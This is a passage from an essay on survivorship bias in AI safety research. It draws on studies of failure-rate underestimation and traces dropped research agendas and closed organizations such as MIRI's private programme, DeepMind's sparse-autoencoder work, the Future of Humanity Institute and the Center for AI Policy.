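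Readers who try to correct for selection still need to know how likely failures are to stay visible. *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that ideal reasoners can undo the bias with a method similar to inverse-probability weighting, which gives more weight to cases that were less likely to stay visible. In the example of the bold groups, if one in ten failures stays visible, the seven visible failures count as 70, and the estimated average falls from 75 to the true value of 34. A reader who thought that one in five stayed visible would get 47. The paper also shows that when people learn from one another's decisions, arbitrarily small errors about how cases are selected can lead to lasting mistakes.

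### How common people think failure is

Readers might still be able to make a rough correction if they knew roughly how often things fail, but Eskreis-Winkler and colleagues (2026) found in *The Failure Gap* that people usually guess too low. In the first of seven studies in their *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* article, they asked people to estimate failure rates in more than 30 areas of life and compared the answers with official statistics. Failure occurred 61% of the time on average, but participants put it at around 41%.

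The average depends on which areas the researchers chose, so 61% is not a general failure rate. People who are unsure may also guess near the middle of the scale, which would be too low wherever failure is common. But such guessing can't explain the whole gap. According to *Mind the Failure Gap*, a newsletter article about the research, participants thought airport screeners missed about 14% of weapons, when the true figure is closer to 70%. They also believed that National Hockey League teams together lose fewer than half of their games, when the true figure must be half because every game has one winner and one loser.

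Eskreis-Winkler and colleagues attribute people's underestimates of failure partly to what others share. They searched about 2.4 million news articles, along with social media and product reviews, and found that failures appeared less often than they occurred. The painkiller Tylenol gives no meaningful relief to around half of its users, yet fewer than 4% of reviews on major retail sites rate it below four stars. In an experiment reported in *The Failure Gap*, reading Amazon reviews of another painkiller, Advil, lowered people's estimate of how often it fails from 30% to 7%, when the true figure was 52%. *New psychology research shows people consistently underestimate how often things go wrong* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) adds that the underestimates shrank when the material reflected the true rate.

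People sometimes overestimate how common a problem is. After the #MeToo movement made sexual misconduct a common topic, participants overestimated how widespread it was, while the same people underestimated heart disease and cancer among women. They seem to have judged frequency by how much they had heard. In AI safety, judging this way would lead people to undercount the groups that closed quietly. Former staff know the most about what went wrong in such a group, but Eskreis-Winkler and colleagues point out that the people closest to a failure also tend to have the strongest motive to keep it to themselves.

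Giving people the true figures changed some of their opinions. One in five educators withdrew their support for school suspensions after learning how many students break the rules each year, and people became less willing to imprison those who miss a court date once they knew how common this was. These results are more encouraging than those of the start-up experiment, perhaps because people received the true rate rather than a warning. A reader who is warned knows that an impression is wrong but not by how much, while one who is given the true rate can use it instead. The two papers dealt with different kinds of belief, so the comparison is only suggestive.

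### Whether experts do better

Most participants in these experiments were lay people, and many knew little about what they were judging. Kara-Yakoubian notes that the failure-gap samples were also mainly Western and educated. AI safety researchers, however, often know people from the groups that failed. This could help them, because in earlier experiments that Lifchits and colleagues cite, people corrected biased evidence with cases they remembered.

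The most relevant evidence on expertise comes from finance. *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements* (Koehler and Mercer, 2009) found that fund companies mostly advertise their better-performing funds. In the paper's experiments, financial professionals took the advertised results at face value, just as novices did, unless the advertisement made the selection obvious. A simple cue about the wider set of funds also reduced the error. Koehler and Mercer conclude that people understand selection well enough but don't think of it unprompted. If so, a researcher who can explain survivorship bias might still forget about it when reading about a successful lab.

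Practice can reduce related mistakes. *Expertise and bias* describes an experiment in which people largely ignored base rates at first but used them almost perfectly by the end of 1,600 trials. Nobody in AI safety gets that kind of practice, since a single research agenda takes years.

No experiment seems to have tested AI safety researchers themselves, or whether knowing failed groups personally protects people from this error. Even if it does, many people in the field lack that knowledge because the field has grown so fast. Nearly two-thirds of those working in it full time in 2025, and possibly more, had started doing so in the previous three years. Most of what they know about MIRI giving up much of its private research in 2020 will have come from other people's accounts.

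## What remains on record when a research agenda is dropped

A newcomer deciding whether to retry a dropped idea needs to know what people attempted, what happened and why they stopped. How much they can find out depends largely on how the work ended. MIRI announced that its main research programme had failed but kept most of the work private. Google DeepMind published the experiments that led it to cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, a tool for studying the inside of neural networks. Ideas that faded without any announcement leave the least to learn from.

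### MIRI's private programme

In 2020 MIRI largely gave up a research programme it had begun three years earlier. Its year-end update (MIRI, 2020) lists the programme's aims: to find "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", to work out which parts of thinking can be made transparent, and to experiment with specific alignment problems. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, had hoped to find a way to build AI without methods like gradient descent. Nearly all current AI is trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers in a neural network little by little to reduce its errors. The resulting systems are hard to understand, even for the people who train them.

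MIRI's research in these years was "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning staff kept their results inside the organization unless they had a particular reason to publish. MIRI did this partly because it feared that some findings would help other people build dangerous AI sooner. Outsiders could therefore follow the programme only through MIRI's own statements. In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress", though it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed".

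By this he meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main effort. The update mentions no experiment or proof that settled the matter. Soares was unsure whether MIRI had carried out the project badly, whether the problem was inherently too hard, or whether the underlying theory was flawed. The answer matters to anyone considering a similar project. If the theory is wrong, nobody should try it again. If MIRI's execution was at fault, a better team might succeed with the same idea, but if the problem is too hard, a better team would probably fail too, at least without many more years.

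The work stopped partly because Soares thought it was going too slowly, given how soon he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across most tasks. Someone who expected AGI decades later could have continued despite the same results. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory. Some staff kept trying to rescue the project, while others moved to different work or left.

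An outsider who judged MIRI by its papers could have missed all of this, and MIRI warns in the update that its public work is "unrepresentative of our research as a whole". The public work that MIRI found most interesting that year included infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's framework for reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses being considered. Anyone can study Kosoy's wider agenda, which was still active in 2025, but readers have little more than a verdict on MIRI's largest effort of those years.

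MIRI's survival as an organization also hides how often it has changed course. MIRI (2024) gives a short history in a later strategy update. Its founders set out in 2000 to create smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. MIRI turned to the alignment problem around 2003 and spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities concerned with existential risk and clear thinking. From 2013 it concentrated on Agent Foundations, a mostly mathematical attempt to understand what an intelligent agent is, and from 2017 to 2020 on the private programme, which MIRI calls "engineering-heavy".

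In 2023 MIRI made policy and communication its priorities, with the main objective of securing an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. By then it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it expected. It still considered policy work very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than any other plan it knew of. One staff member dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. Soares and Yudkowsky held a more radical view than the organization as a whole. They believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at all until it had found ways to make people smarter. In the update, MIRI repeats the verdict of 2020 but doesn't say which of Soares's explanations turned out to be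 right.

MIRI has kept to this course. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares argued for a halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for a general audience. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), part of an annual index of research agendas, put MIRI's Agent Foundations work in its "Graveyard" of inactive projects and noted that some of the researchers still work on alignment elsewhere. Agent Foundations is a different programme from the one Soares wrote off in 2020, but a reader who knows only that "MIRI's research failed" could easily confuse the two.

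### Sparse autoencoders and a published negative result

Sparse autoencoders belong to mechanistic interpretability, where a basic difficulty is that a single neuron in a network often responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. If *x* is the list of numbers that the first network computes at some point while it processes a text, the autoencoder approximates it as

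*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *b* is a constant and each *d* is a fixed direction, called a feature. Each *f* measures how strongly that feature is present in the text. Training rewards the autoencoder for an accurate approximation and penalizes it for using many features at once, so nearly all the *f*s are zero for any given text. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to one recognizable concept, such as deception.

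In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025), Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether this helps with the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' chatbot prompts, including kinds of prompts that were not in the detector's training data. They compared autoencoder features with a linear probe, a much simpler tool. A probe calculates a single weighted sum of the numbers in *x*, using weights learned from examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless.

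The probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. A detector using only one autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. A detector combining about 20 features fitted them and also worked on new prompts of the same kinds, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar kinds. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Smith and colleagues made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though they kept them as one tool among others.

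Critics objected that the test could not support so broad a conclusion. A probe needs labelled examples, so its user must already know what to look for, whereas autoencoders appeal largely because they might reveal something nobody thought to look for. And when a probe is almost perfect at a task, no rival can do much better. These seem fair objections to abandoning the method altogether, but weaker ones to a single team changing its priorities. Outsiders can join the argument because Smith and colleagues described the task, the comparison and the results, whereas nobody outside MIRI could have raised a comparable objection to its decision in 2020.

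Later in 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues on the same team set out a new direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the next edition of the annual index, describes pragmatic interpretability as using lightweight tools, including probes, to work on concrete safety problems instead of fully reverse-engineering the model. Researchers judge progress by results on measurable stand-in tasks.

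The field as a whole didn't drop sparse autoencoders. Arb Research lists 44 papers and posts on sparse coding, the family of methods that includes them, for the year to November 2025. Only one agenda in that edition, attacks on current models, has more. Pragmatic interpretability has three. Some of the 44 came out before the negative result, and others must have been under way already, so the total can't show how readers reacted to it. But someone looking only at the volume of work would not guess that a leading team had just cut back.

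In February 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* added to the evidence against the method by testing it on artificial data for which the true features were known. The autoencoders accounted for about 71% of the variance in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. An autoencoder can reconstruct its input fairly well with the wrong features because many different sets of directions can add up to roughly the same numbers. Anyone who measured progress by reconstruction could therefore have thought the method was working much better than it was.

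This result partly answers the objection to DeepMind's test. If autoencoders miss most of the true features even under controlled conditions, they are less promising for discovering unknown ones. However, artificial data may differ in important ways from the activations of a real language model, and a method that finds a tenth of the features could still be useful if those are the right ones.

### Redwood's injury classifier

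Publishing the data doesn't always reveal why a project failed. In 2021, Redwood Research set out to train a language model that would never continue a story with someone getting hurt. The goal was to show that a system could avoid a particular kind of failure extremely reliably. The staff trained a second model, a classifier, to reject continuations that contained injuries. They then searched for injuries it missed and trained it on them, a technique called adversarial training.

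In a 2022 account of what it had learned, Redwood said it had fallen well short of its goal. The classifier still made mistakes on ordinary random samples, and adversarial training had not lowered its failure rate on them. Redwood also said the outcome did not establish a negative result about adversarial training, because poor choices in its own training process could explain it.

Soares described much the same uncertainty at MIRI, but Redwood's readers are in a better position because they know the task and the training method, so they can judge which choices were poor and try again with different ones. The 2023 edition of the annual index mentions the project only in passing, as "Redwood's defunct harmlessness finetunes". By then Redwood was working on AI control, which looks for ways to use an AI system safely even if the system is trying to cause harm. Someone who learned about Redwood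 from its current work would have little reason to look up the older project.

### Ideas that faded without an announcement

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning treats a person and a robot as partners in a game. Both do well when the person's wishes are fulfilled, but only the person knows them, so the robot has to infer them from what the person does. This uncertainty gives the robot a reason to ask questions and, under some conditions, to let the person switch it off.

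Impact measures are meant to stop an AI system from causing side effects that nobody thought to forbid. The system pursues its task but receives a penalty for changing the world more than necessary, for instance by making other goals much easier or harder to achieve. It is hard to define "change" so that the penalty prevents harm without making the system useless.

Factored cognition breaks a hard question into many small ones. Different people or AI models answer the small questions without seeing the whole problem, and others combine the answers. If this works, people could check an answer by checking its parts, even if no one person could have produced it. The nonprofit Ought ran experiments on this before it developed Elicit, an AI research assistant.

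All three ideas came up in an online forum discussion of which approaches to alignment the field had more or less abandoned. One participant asked whether this meant "correctly abandoned" or only that people had stopped working on them, and the person who started the discussion meant the latter. Nobody produced a result that refuted any of the ideas. One participant agreed that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning had been largely abandoned but still thought it was basically the right idea. In this participant's view, the difficulty was making it work when the designers' assumptions about people are wrong.

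The participants disagreed about which ideas had been abandoned. One suggested that the field had gone back to quantilizers by accident. A quantilizer picks at random from the better actions in a range already known to be fairly safe, instead of searching for the single best action. When companies train language models by reinforcement learning, they often get a similar effect by penalizing the model for straying too far from its earlier behavior, though they do this mainly to keep the output from turning into nonsense. Others denied that the field had abandoned two more ideas on the list.

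When a research agenda ends without an announcement, outsiders can't tell whether the idea was any good, or even whether work on it has stopped. They also can't tell whether researchers found a fatal flaw, lost their funding, or moved to a more exciting topic, or whether the one person who cared took another job.

### Forty-eight agendas, two years later

The annual index began in 2023 as a response to this problem. Its lead author, Gavin, complained in the first edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, that the field had no common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why, what is renamed". He thought the live agendas had changed completely since he entered the field about five years earlier. He included any agenda he knew of that at least one person had worked on recently, and he expected the list to contain more than ten errors.

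Three editions are available, so readers can trace what became of the agendas on the first list. The count below covers every entry with a summary in the four parts of the 2023 edition that are organized by type of research. It excludes the fifth part, which covers organizations that pursue many agendas. Activation engineering, which steers a model by altering its internal activity, has two entries but counts once. The total is 48 agendas, 18 of them in the part headed "Theory".

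An agenda counts as keeping its name if a later edition has an active entry whose heading includes the distinctive part of the old name. It counts as renamed or merged if an active entry under another name has much the same aim. All other agendas count as absent, including those that a later edition lists as inactive or as having produced nothing public that year.

| Status of the 48 agendas from 2023 | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
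|---|---|---|
| Kept its name | 31 | 12 |
| Renamed or merged | 7 | 19 |
| Absent from the active list | 10 | 17 |

After two years, about a third of the agendas were absent and only a quarter had kept their names. Natural abstractions, the study of whether different minds tend to form the same concepts, kept its name. The work most closely related to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning appears as "reward learning" in 2023 and as "assistance games" in 2025, when Arb Research lists five papers or posts on it. The claim on the forum that people had largely abandoned the idea was therefore too strong. Mild optimisation, which includes quantilizers, also has active entries in all three editions. Impact measures have no entry of their own in any edition.

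Factored cognition is harder to trace. The 2023 edition includes Elicit but describes its separation from Ought only as "pivot/spinoff of some sort happened". Elicit is listed again in 2024 but not in 2025. However, the 2024 edition raises the possibility that models that reason step by step are a return of factored cognition, one of several cases in which a dropped idea may have come back in another form.

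Some of the change in names reflects how the index was organized more than changes in the field. For the 2025 edition, Arb Research reorganized the entries around types of solution and paid less attention to the people behind them, so entries named after a group were often merged into broader ones. For example, the Center on Long-Term Risk and FOCAL, a university group, both study cooperation between AI systems. Each had its own entry in 2023, but the 2025 edition covers their subject under "Theory for aligning multiple AIs". A reader who searched for the old names would wrongly conclude that the work had stopped.

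An agenda's absence from one edition of a review is weak evidence that it has been dropped. The first version of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* left out Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces social instincts, in the hope of building something similar into AI. The editors added an entry after he pointed out the omission in a comment. The 2025 edition lists six papers or posts on his agenda under another name.

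A project at Anthropic on reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions had no public output in 2024. A year later, "chain of thought monitoring" had 17 papers and posts, with contributors from many organizations. Someone who had checked in 2024 might have dismissed the idea.

An agenda can also continue after the team that made it famous is gone. OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person. After OpenAI disbanded the team, readers of the index's 2024 edition questioned whether its agenda still belonged on the list. One had seen no new work from OpenAI towards that goal, but a contributor to the index replied that the agenda was still very active elsewhere. The agenda is listed as renamed in the count because the 2025 edition has a section on using existing models to align later ones, with a note that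 OpenAI has no named successor to the team.

The absent agendas were mostly small. The 2023 edition estimates the number of full-time workers for 14 of the 17, and 12 of those estimates are eight or fewer. One agenda was a single researcher's plan to find out whether a certain type of model really learns from its own trial and error. Such a project may end more because of changes in one person's career than because of flaws in the idea.

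A few dropped agendas left an explanation. The 2023 edition lists a post-mortem among the outputs of a small group that studied the "sharp left turn", a feared moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly outgrow its good behavior. The 2024 edition puts a project on interactions between language models in its graveyard without giving a reason. The editors say they contacted people from most of the agendas that seemed to have gone quiet in 2025, so they may know more than they had room to print. Even so, the index is a much better record of which agendas were dropped than of why.

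### What this does to the case for experiments over theory

MIRI's 2017–2020 programme is a poor example of theory being less productive than experiments, though people who hold that view often point to MIRI, as some of McLean's respondents did. By MIRI's own description the programme was heavy on engineering, and it included experiments. It was unusual in trying to avoid the methods that produce nearly all modern AI, but its failure can't show that theoretical work fails, especially since its director didn't know whether the theory was to blame. Agent Foundations would be a better example. MIRI has stopped that work too, but others have continued it, and the 2025 edition lists ten papers and posts under that heading.

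On a rough count, theory agendas seem to have fared worse than the others. Of the 18 agendas that the 2023 edition classed as theory, 8 (44%) were absent from the active list two years later, compared with 9 (30%) of the other 30, which were mostly empirical.

The gap depends on three doubtful cases among the eight. One belongs to the company Conjecture, which according to Arb Research is still active but published nothing relevant in 2025. Another is the use of causal models to understand agents, which no longer has an entry, although Google DeepMind still has a working group on it. The last is shard theory, which explains an AI system's behavior as the product of many competing influences. By 2024, the work that grew out of it had become more of an experimental agenda. If these three count as continuing, theory's share of absences falls to 5 in 18, or 28%.

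The project on interactions between language models is one of the doubtful cases on the other side, because the 2025 edition has new entries on systems of several AIs. If it also counts as continuing, 8 of the 30 are absent, or 27%. With so few agendas and so many judgement calls, the count can't show that either kind of work lasts longer. An agenda that lasts longer isn't necessarily better, either. Research on sparse autoencoders had one of its busiest years while the evidence against them was building up.

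It isn't clear which way the missing failures bias the comparison. If theoretical ideas such as impact measures tend to be dropped without a published account, while empirical teams publish their negative results, then by Denrell's argument we would expect people to overrate theory. Yet most people in the field seem to rate it low. MIRI's fame may be one reason, since a single well-known disappointment can affect opinion more than many that few people heard about. Those nine absences suggest that empirical projects are also dropped without a published account, and a published failure like Redwood's gets little attention once the organization has moved on to other work.

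The record gives little support to Garriga-Alonso's argument that theory's past failures count against it. Many theoretical agendas ended or shrank, but so did many empirical ones, and in most cases nobody has shown that the idea was at fault. Hubinger's argument for experiments is stronger because it rests on the arrival of capable models rather than on past failures, and nothing in the history of dropped agendas counts against it.

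The contrast between MIRI and Google DeepMind supports openness more clearly than it supports experiments. Failed experiments can teach other people something, which is another argument for running them. The work on sparse autoencoders, for example, found a task on which a simpler tool does better and showed that a common measure of success can mislead. MIRI's programme left nothing comparable, but much of this difference comes from MIRI's decision to keep its work private. Theorists can publish failed proofs and counterexamples, and a company can run experiments and never release the results.

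## What remains on record when an organization closes

After a research agenda ends, its papers usually stay online and other people can take it up. An organization that closes loses the staff who answered questions about it and maintained its website. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that the institute (FHI) lost the ability to update its site in 2022, two years before it closed. On the day of the closure, a landing page with a four-paragraph statement replaced the site. Sandberg, one of FHI's first researchers, cites Internet Archive copies of many of its old pages.

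### What directories leave out

The field's main public map is at AISafety.com. Its makers wrote in *Map of AI Safety v2*, their announcement of the current version, that they saw value in showing discontinued projects and had added a graveyard for them, which is more than most directories offer. A complete graveyard would give readers the names of failed groups, which they need for the test that Lifchits and colleagues derived, but it would not give them a survival rate. In March 2026 the map's list of current groups had no founding or closing dates, so nobody could use it to work out how many of the groups that started in 2018, for example, were still open.

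Failure First's *AI Safety Organisations*, a smaller directory, gives founding years for most of its entries but no closing dates. It marks all 117 entries as active, so a survival rate calculated from it would be 100%. Some entries are duplicates, or websites about the field rather than organizations. The directory lists both the US AI Safety Institute and the centre that replaced it in 2025 as active. MIRI's entry still lists agent foundations as a programme, although MIRI has stopped that work.

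Official records are also incomplete. US nonprofits have to file an annual return, Form 990, with the tax authorities, but Hernandez Ortiz (2022) warns in *Organizational Discontinuity in Nonprofit Organizations* that these returns overrepresent big organizations, which have the staff to file them, and often miss changes in what an organization does. According to Innovators Magazine, charity evaluators and data platforms focus so heavily on active groups that defunct ones are almost absent. Even a perfect register of nonprofits would omit FHI, which was part of a university, and safety teams inside AI companies.

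According to *Life, Death, and Zombies*, a paper on how nonprofits end, the only reliable way to find out whether a nonprofit has closed is to contact it or the organizations around it. This works best soon after a closure. Hernandez Ortiz points out that phone numbers and email addresses lapse when a group stops work, so a researcher who depends on them will get a skewed sample of closures.

### How people explain the end of their own organization

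In 1996, Mark Hager and colleagues published a study of how closed nonprofits explained their own closure. The study was part of a long-running project in Minneapolis and St. Paul, which *How Nonprofits Close* (Duckles, Hager and Galaskiewicz, 2005) describes in more detail. The researchers drew a random sample of the area's public charities from a 1979 list, interviewed 229 of them in 1980 and 1981, and followed them until 1994. Because they chose the sample before anyone knew which charities would fail, they avoided the mistake of studying only survivors.

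By 1994, 74 organizations had left the study, 39 of them because they had closed. The others had merged, moved away or changed into something else. Hager tried to interview people from 37 of the closed organizations and succeeded with 31. For the other six, he either found nobody or was refused. Most of the 31 had been very small, with few or no paid staff, and their average age at closure was about 13 years.

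Even this careful study depended on what former directors and board members chose to tell. For 21 of the organizations, Hager found only one person to interview, and some of the organizations had been closed for more than ten years. A few people seemed to have told their story many times, while others seemed to be putting it together for the first time. When he found more than one witness, their accounts sometimes conflicted. Duckles and colleagues do not think anyone lied, but they note that many of these people had taken the blame for the closure.

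The reasons for closing varied widely. One arts organization closed after its two directors divorced, which left too few staff to run it, and one director moved to another city. None of this reflects on the quality of the art or the demand for it. Other nonprofits close because they have achieved what they set out to do.

Closures that people attribute to money are harder to interpret. Duckles and colleagues point out that donors can leave because a programme has failed, but their leaving can also cause the failure. "We ran out of money" is true in both cases, but it counts against the programme only in the first.

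A group's closure is weak evidence that its idea was bad. Suppose half of all safety groups have a bad idea, and 60% of those close within ten years. Suppose 40% of the groups with a good idea also close in that time, because they too can lose a funder, a host institution or a founder. Learning only that a group has closed should then raise the probability that its idea was bad from 50% to 60%. A stronger conclusion requires knowing why the group closed.

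### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 with three years of funding from the technology entrepreneur James Martin. The institute studied large questions about humanity's future, at first mostly the ethics of human enhancement, and took up AI as a main subject from about 2011. Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) brought it fame and new donors. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 gift was then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, where FHI was based. Just before the pandemic, FHI had around 40 staff.

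In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. It allowed occasional exceptions, but lead researchers and many of the junior ones left, and a large part of the 2018 grant was never spent. Late in 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts of those who remained. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, learned of the closure the following March from a university IT worker who told him to return his computer. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

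Sandberg writes that the faculty's bureaucracy gradually suffocated FHI. He reports that getting one small grant into the institute's account took 308 emails after both the funder and the university had approved it. For *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough interviewed former staff, who all believed that the freezes were meant to throttle their work. Bostrom told him that the faculty was used to hiring someone to teach ancient philosophy for forty years, whereas FHI wanted to hire quickly and change its topics as it learned. Bostrom wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

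Under the heading "Where we failed", however, Sandberg lists only organizational failures and none in the research. He thinks FHI put too little effort into university politics and several times misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages. He also thinks it kept its informal structure for too long as it grew.

Some insiders put more of the blame on management. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator at FHI, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his letter he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. The letter eventually reached the faculty. Bostrom considered it well-meant but said it set FHI back administratively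 by about a year.

The faculty's version is almost entirely missing. Its chair declined to be interviewed, and the university answered Ough's detailed questions with a short statement it had already issued, which says it regularly reviews how best to organize research. The only specific reason on record, that Oxford lacked the capacity to manage FHI, comes from Bostrom's report of what the university told him.

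The freeze began in 2020, so neither Cotton-Barratt's letter nor the 2022 collapse of FTX, which embarrassed many groups close to effective altruism, caused it. In January 2023 an offensive email about race that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public. The university suspended him and cleared him in August, and he says the university told him the email played no part in the closure. These events may still have made it harder to save FHI. The senior staff considered hiring a chief executive, moving to another part of Oxford, or leaving the university, but they were reluctant to give up the Oxford name.

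The university's rules and FHI's management probably both mattered, since strict rules do more damage to a group on bad terms with the people who apply them. Ough mentions that the Global Priorities Institute, a similar but more conventionally academic group, survived the same faculty's bureaucracy, so the rules alone were not enough to close an institute. But FHI's growth would have strained its relationship with the faculty under any director. It had become larger than the faculty that housed it, and it employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers.

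### What the closure shows about universities

The Future of Humanity Institute closed because it lost its university host, though it still had money and other people were taking up its ideas. Cost and speed, the usual objections to doing safety work at universities, had little to do with the closure.

The FHI case does support a different objection, which is that a donor who compares only the published work of surviving centres will not see the projects that administrative trouble prevented. Sandberg says it was nearly impossible to hire senior people whose home discipline was not philosophy. Early in the pandemic, the FHI researcher Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project and was offered a grant to extend it worldwide, but the university's procedures made the money too difficult to accept. Such trouble is evidently common, because a separate nonprofit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative,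 exists partly to help university groups get around it.

Plenty of university groups have survived, however. In March 2026, the AISafety.com map still listed the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, whose first executive director was Ó hÉigeartaigh, and a newer centre for AI governance at Oxford itself. Their survival shows that a university need not be hostile to the subject, though it doesn't prove that the groups reduce risk.

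FHI's successors complicate the comparison. The Centre for the Governance of AI began as a team inside FHI in 2017, became its largest team, and left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. A newcomer who finds it in a directory today will probably count it as a success for independent nonprofits, although it spent its first four years at a university and recruited its early staff there. Former FHI researchers also helped to found the AI Objectives Institute and a start-up that works on safe AI. If observers credit each group's achievements to its current form, they will blame universities for FHI's closure without crediting them for the groups that started there.

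Treating every successor organization as evidence in favor of universities would be just as wrong. Some of their founders would have done similar work elsewhere, and FHI attracted unusual people whom most departments would not have hired. One former member quoted by Sandberg doubts that anyone could reproduce the institute by copying its structure, because so much depended on the right people.

FHI lasted nineteen years, a long time for an institute that began with three years of funding. Its affiliation with Oxford gave it respectability when few academics took its subjects seriously, which helped it attract visitors and talk to governments. It ran into trouble when it had enough money to grow quickly. The case suggests that a university can be a good place to start unusual research but a difficult place to expand it. It is much weaker evidence about groups that fit their department, such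 as a few computer scientists who publish at the same conferences as their colleagues.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) worked in Washington from 2023 to 2025 to persuade Congress to pass laws against catastrophic risks from AI. Its most ambitious proposal was a licensing system for advanced AI, with evaluations by independent auditors and emergency powers for the government. It also promoted measures more likely to pass, such as protection for whistleblowers. Its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional staffers and ran eight briefings and a demonstration day, where research teams showed staffers some of the dangers.

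CAIP closed because it could not raise enough money. In September 2025 a former employee published a post-mortem that blamed both CAIP and its funders. The author thought CAIP's worst mistake was probably hiring too quickly. Some employees had jobs that did not suit them, and the team lacked certain skills, including technical expertise. Without a clear direction, staff developed different ideas about how to pursue the mission, and two founding members left early.

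The author complained that funders set too high a standard for advocacy groups. Many funders have a background in research, the author argued, and prefer projects with immediate, concrete results. A lobbying group may spend years building relationships before it has anything to show.

The author initially believed that funders were broadly opposed to advocacy. Several people who knew the funding world then said that CAIP had mostly caused its own difficulties, and the author came to give its mistakes more weight. That is a reason to trust the account, since people seldom revise such a story against their own side. But the author also appealed for donations to advocacy and for someone to found a "CAIP 2.0", which gave them some motive to describe the closure as a gap that money could fill. CAIP's executive director also argued for more advocacy in his own series of posts.

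The post-mortem is the main source for the funders' reasons. Some apparently worried that a weak group would use up the little time policymakers have for AI safety. Others feared that lobbying could backfire by making the subject a partisan issue or locking in a bad law. A donor could reasonably hold these views and still think that a better group should do the same work. Funders were also not unanimous, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the field's largest, had supported CAIP more than once.

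None of this shows whether CAIP was good at advocacy. In three cases, congressional offices accepted its changes to their draft bills, and one change gave a safety office broader powers. It also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the offices behind them quoted it in their press releases. This suggests that some offices took CAIP seriously, but nobody knows what they would have done without it. The post-mortem acknowledges this and says that CAIP was set up mainly for future impact, with contacts that would be most useful at a critical moment. CAIP closed before anyone could test that plan.

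The case is even weaker as evidence about advocacy in general. Donors decided not to keep CAIP going, and the people it lobbied had no say in that. The closure shows that frank warnings of catastrophe were hard to fund, at least for this team. It doesn't confirm that politicians respond better to a broader message, though someone who looked only at the groups still lobbying Congress about AI might conclude that they do. One of those groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation, deals with present harms as well as catastrophic risks.

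CAIP's closure does not seem to have discouraged the field from advocacy either. At the leaders' meeting in February 2026, five months after the post-mortem, attendees placed advocacy and policy among the areas that most deserved more resources. They may have concluded, like the former employee, that the field needed more of this work and had lost one of the few groups doing it.

### Groups that left little or no explanation

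FHI and CAIP are unusually well documented. AI Safety Support, a group that helped build the field, closed in 2023. It still has an entry on the AISafety.com map because its website hosts a long list of resources that people still use. The entry lists this as the group's main function now but gives no reason why its other work ended. A reader could easily mistake it for a small, healthy organization that specializes in collecting links.

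The status of Ought, the nonprofit that developed Elicit, is even less clear. In March 2026 the map still listed it among the groups that do empirical research, more than two years after the annual index recorded that Elicit had separated from Ought. Neither source makes clear whether Ought had stopped its research, handed it to Elicit, or become inactive.

Hernandez Ortiz argues that researchers should stop dividing nonprofits into living and dead, because not all closures are formal, and an organization may stop for a time or continue as part of another. In *Organizational Discontinuity in Nonprofit Organizations*, she combined official records with traces on the internet to find out what had happened to charities that were active in 2003 but showed no sign of activity in 2019. She calls this method an organizational autopsy, and someone could use it to study AI safety groups. It can establish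 that a group stopped, and often roughly when, but not always why. To learn why, a researcher would still have to talk to the people involved, preferably more than one of them.

The surviving accounts of closed organizations probably make failed ideas look rarer than they are. People who still believe in a closed group's mission have a reason to write about it, because they hope someone will continue the work. They are likely to blame the closure on the loss of a host institution or a lack of money, and they may be right, as Sandberg seems to be about FHI. Someone who has stopped believing in the idea has less to gain from explaining this publicly, and may just take another job. This inference rests on two well-documented cases and a few obscure ones, so it could be wrong. But it fits the fact that one of the field's plainest admissions of a failed research programme came from MIRI, which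 had the staff and money to work on something else.

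## How funding decides which approaches survive to be judged

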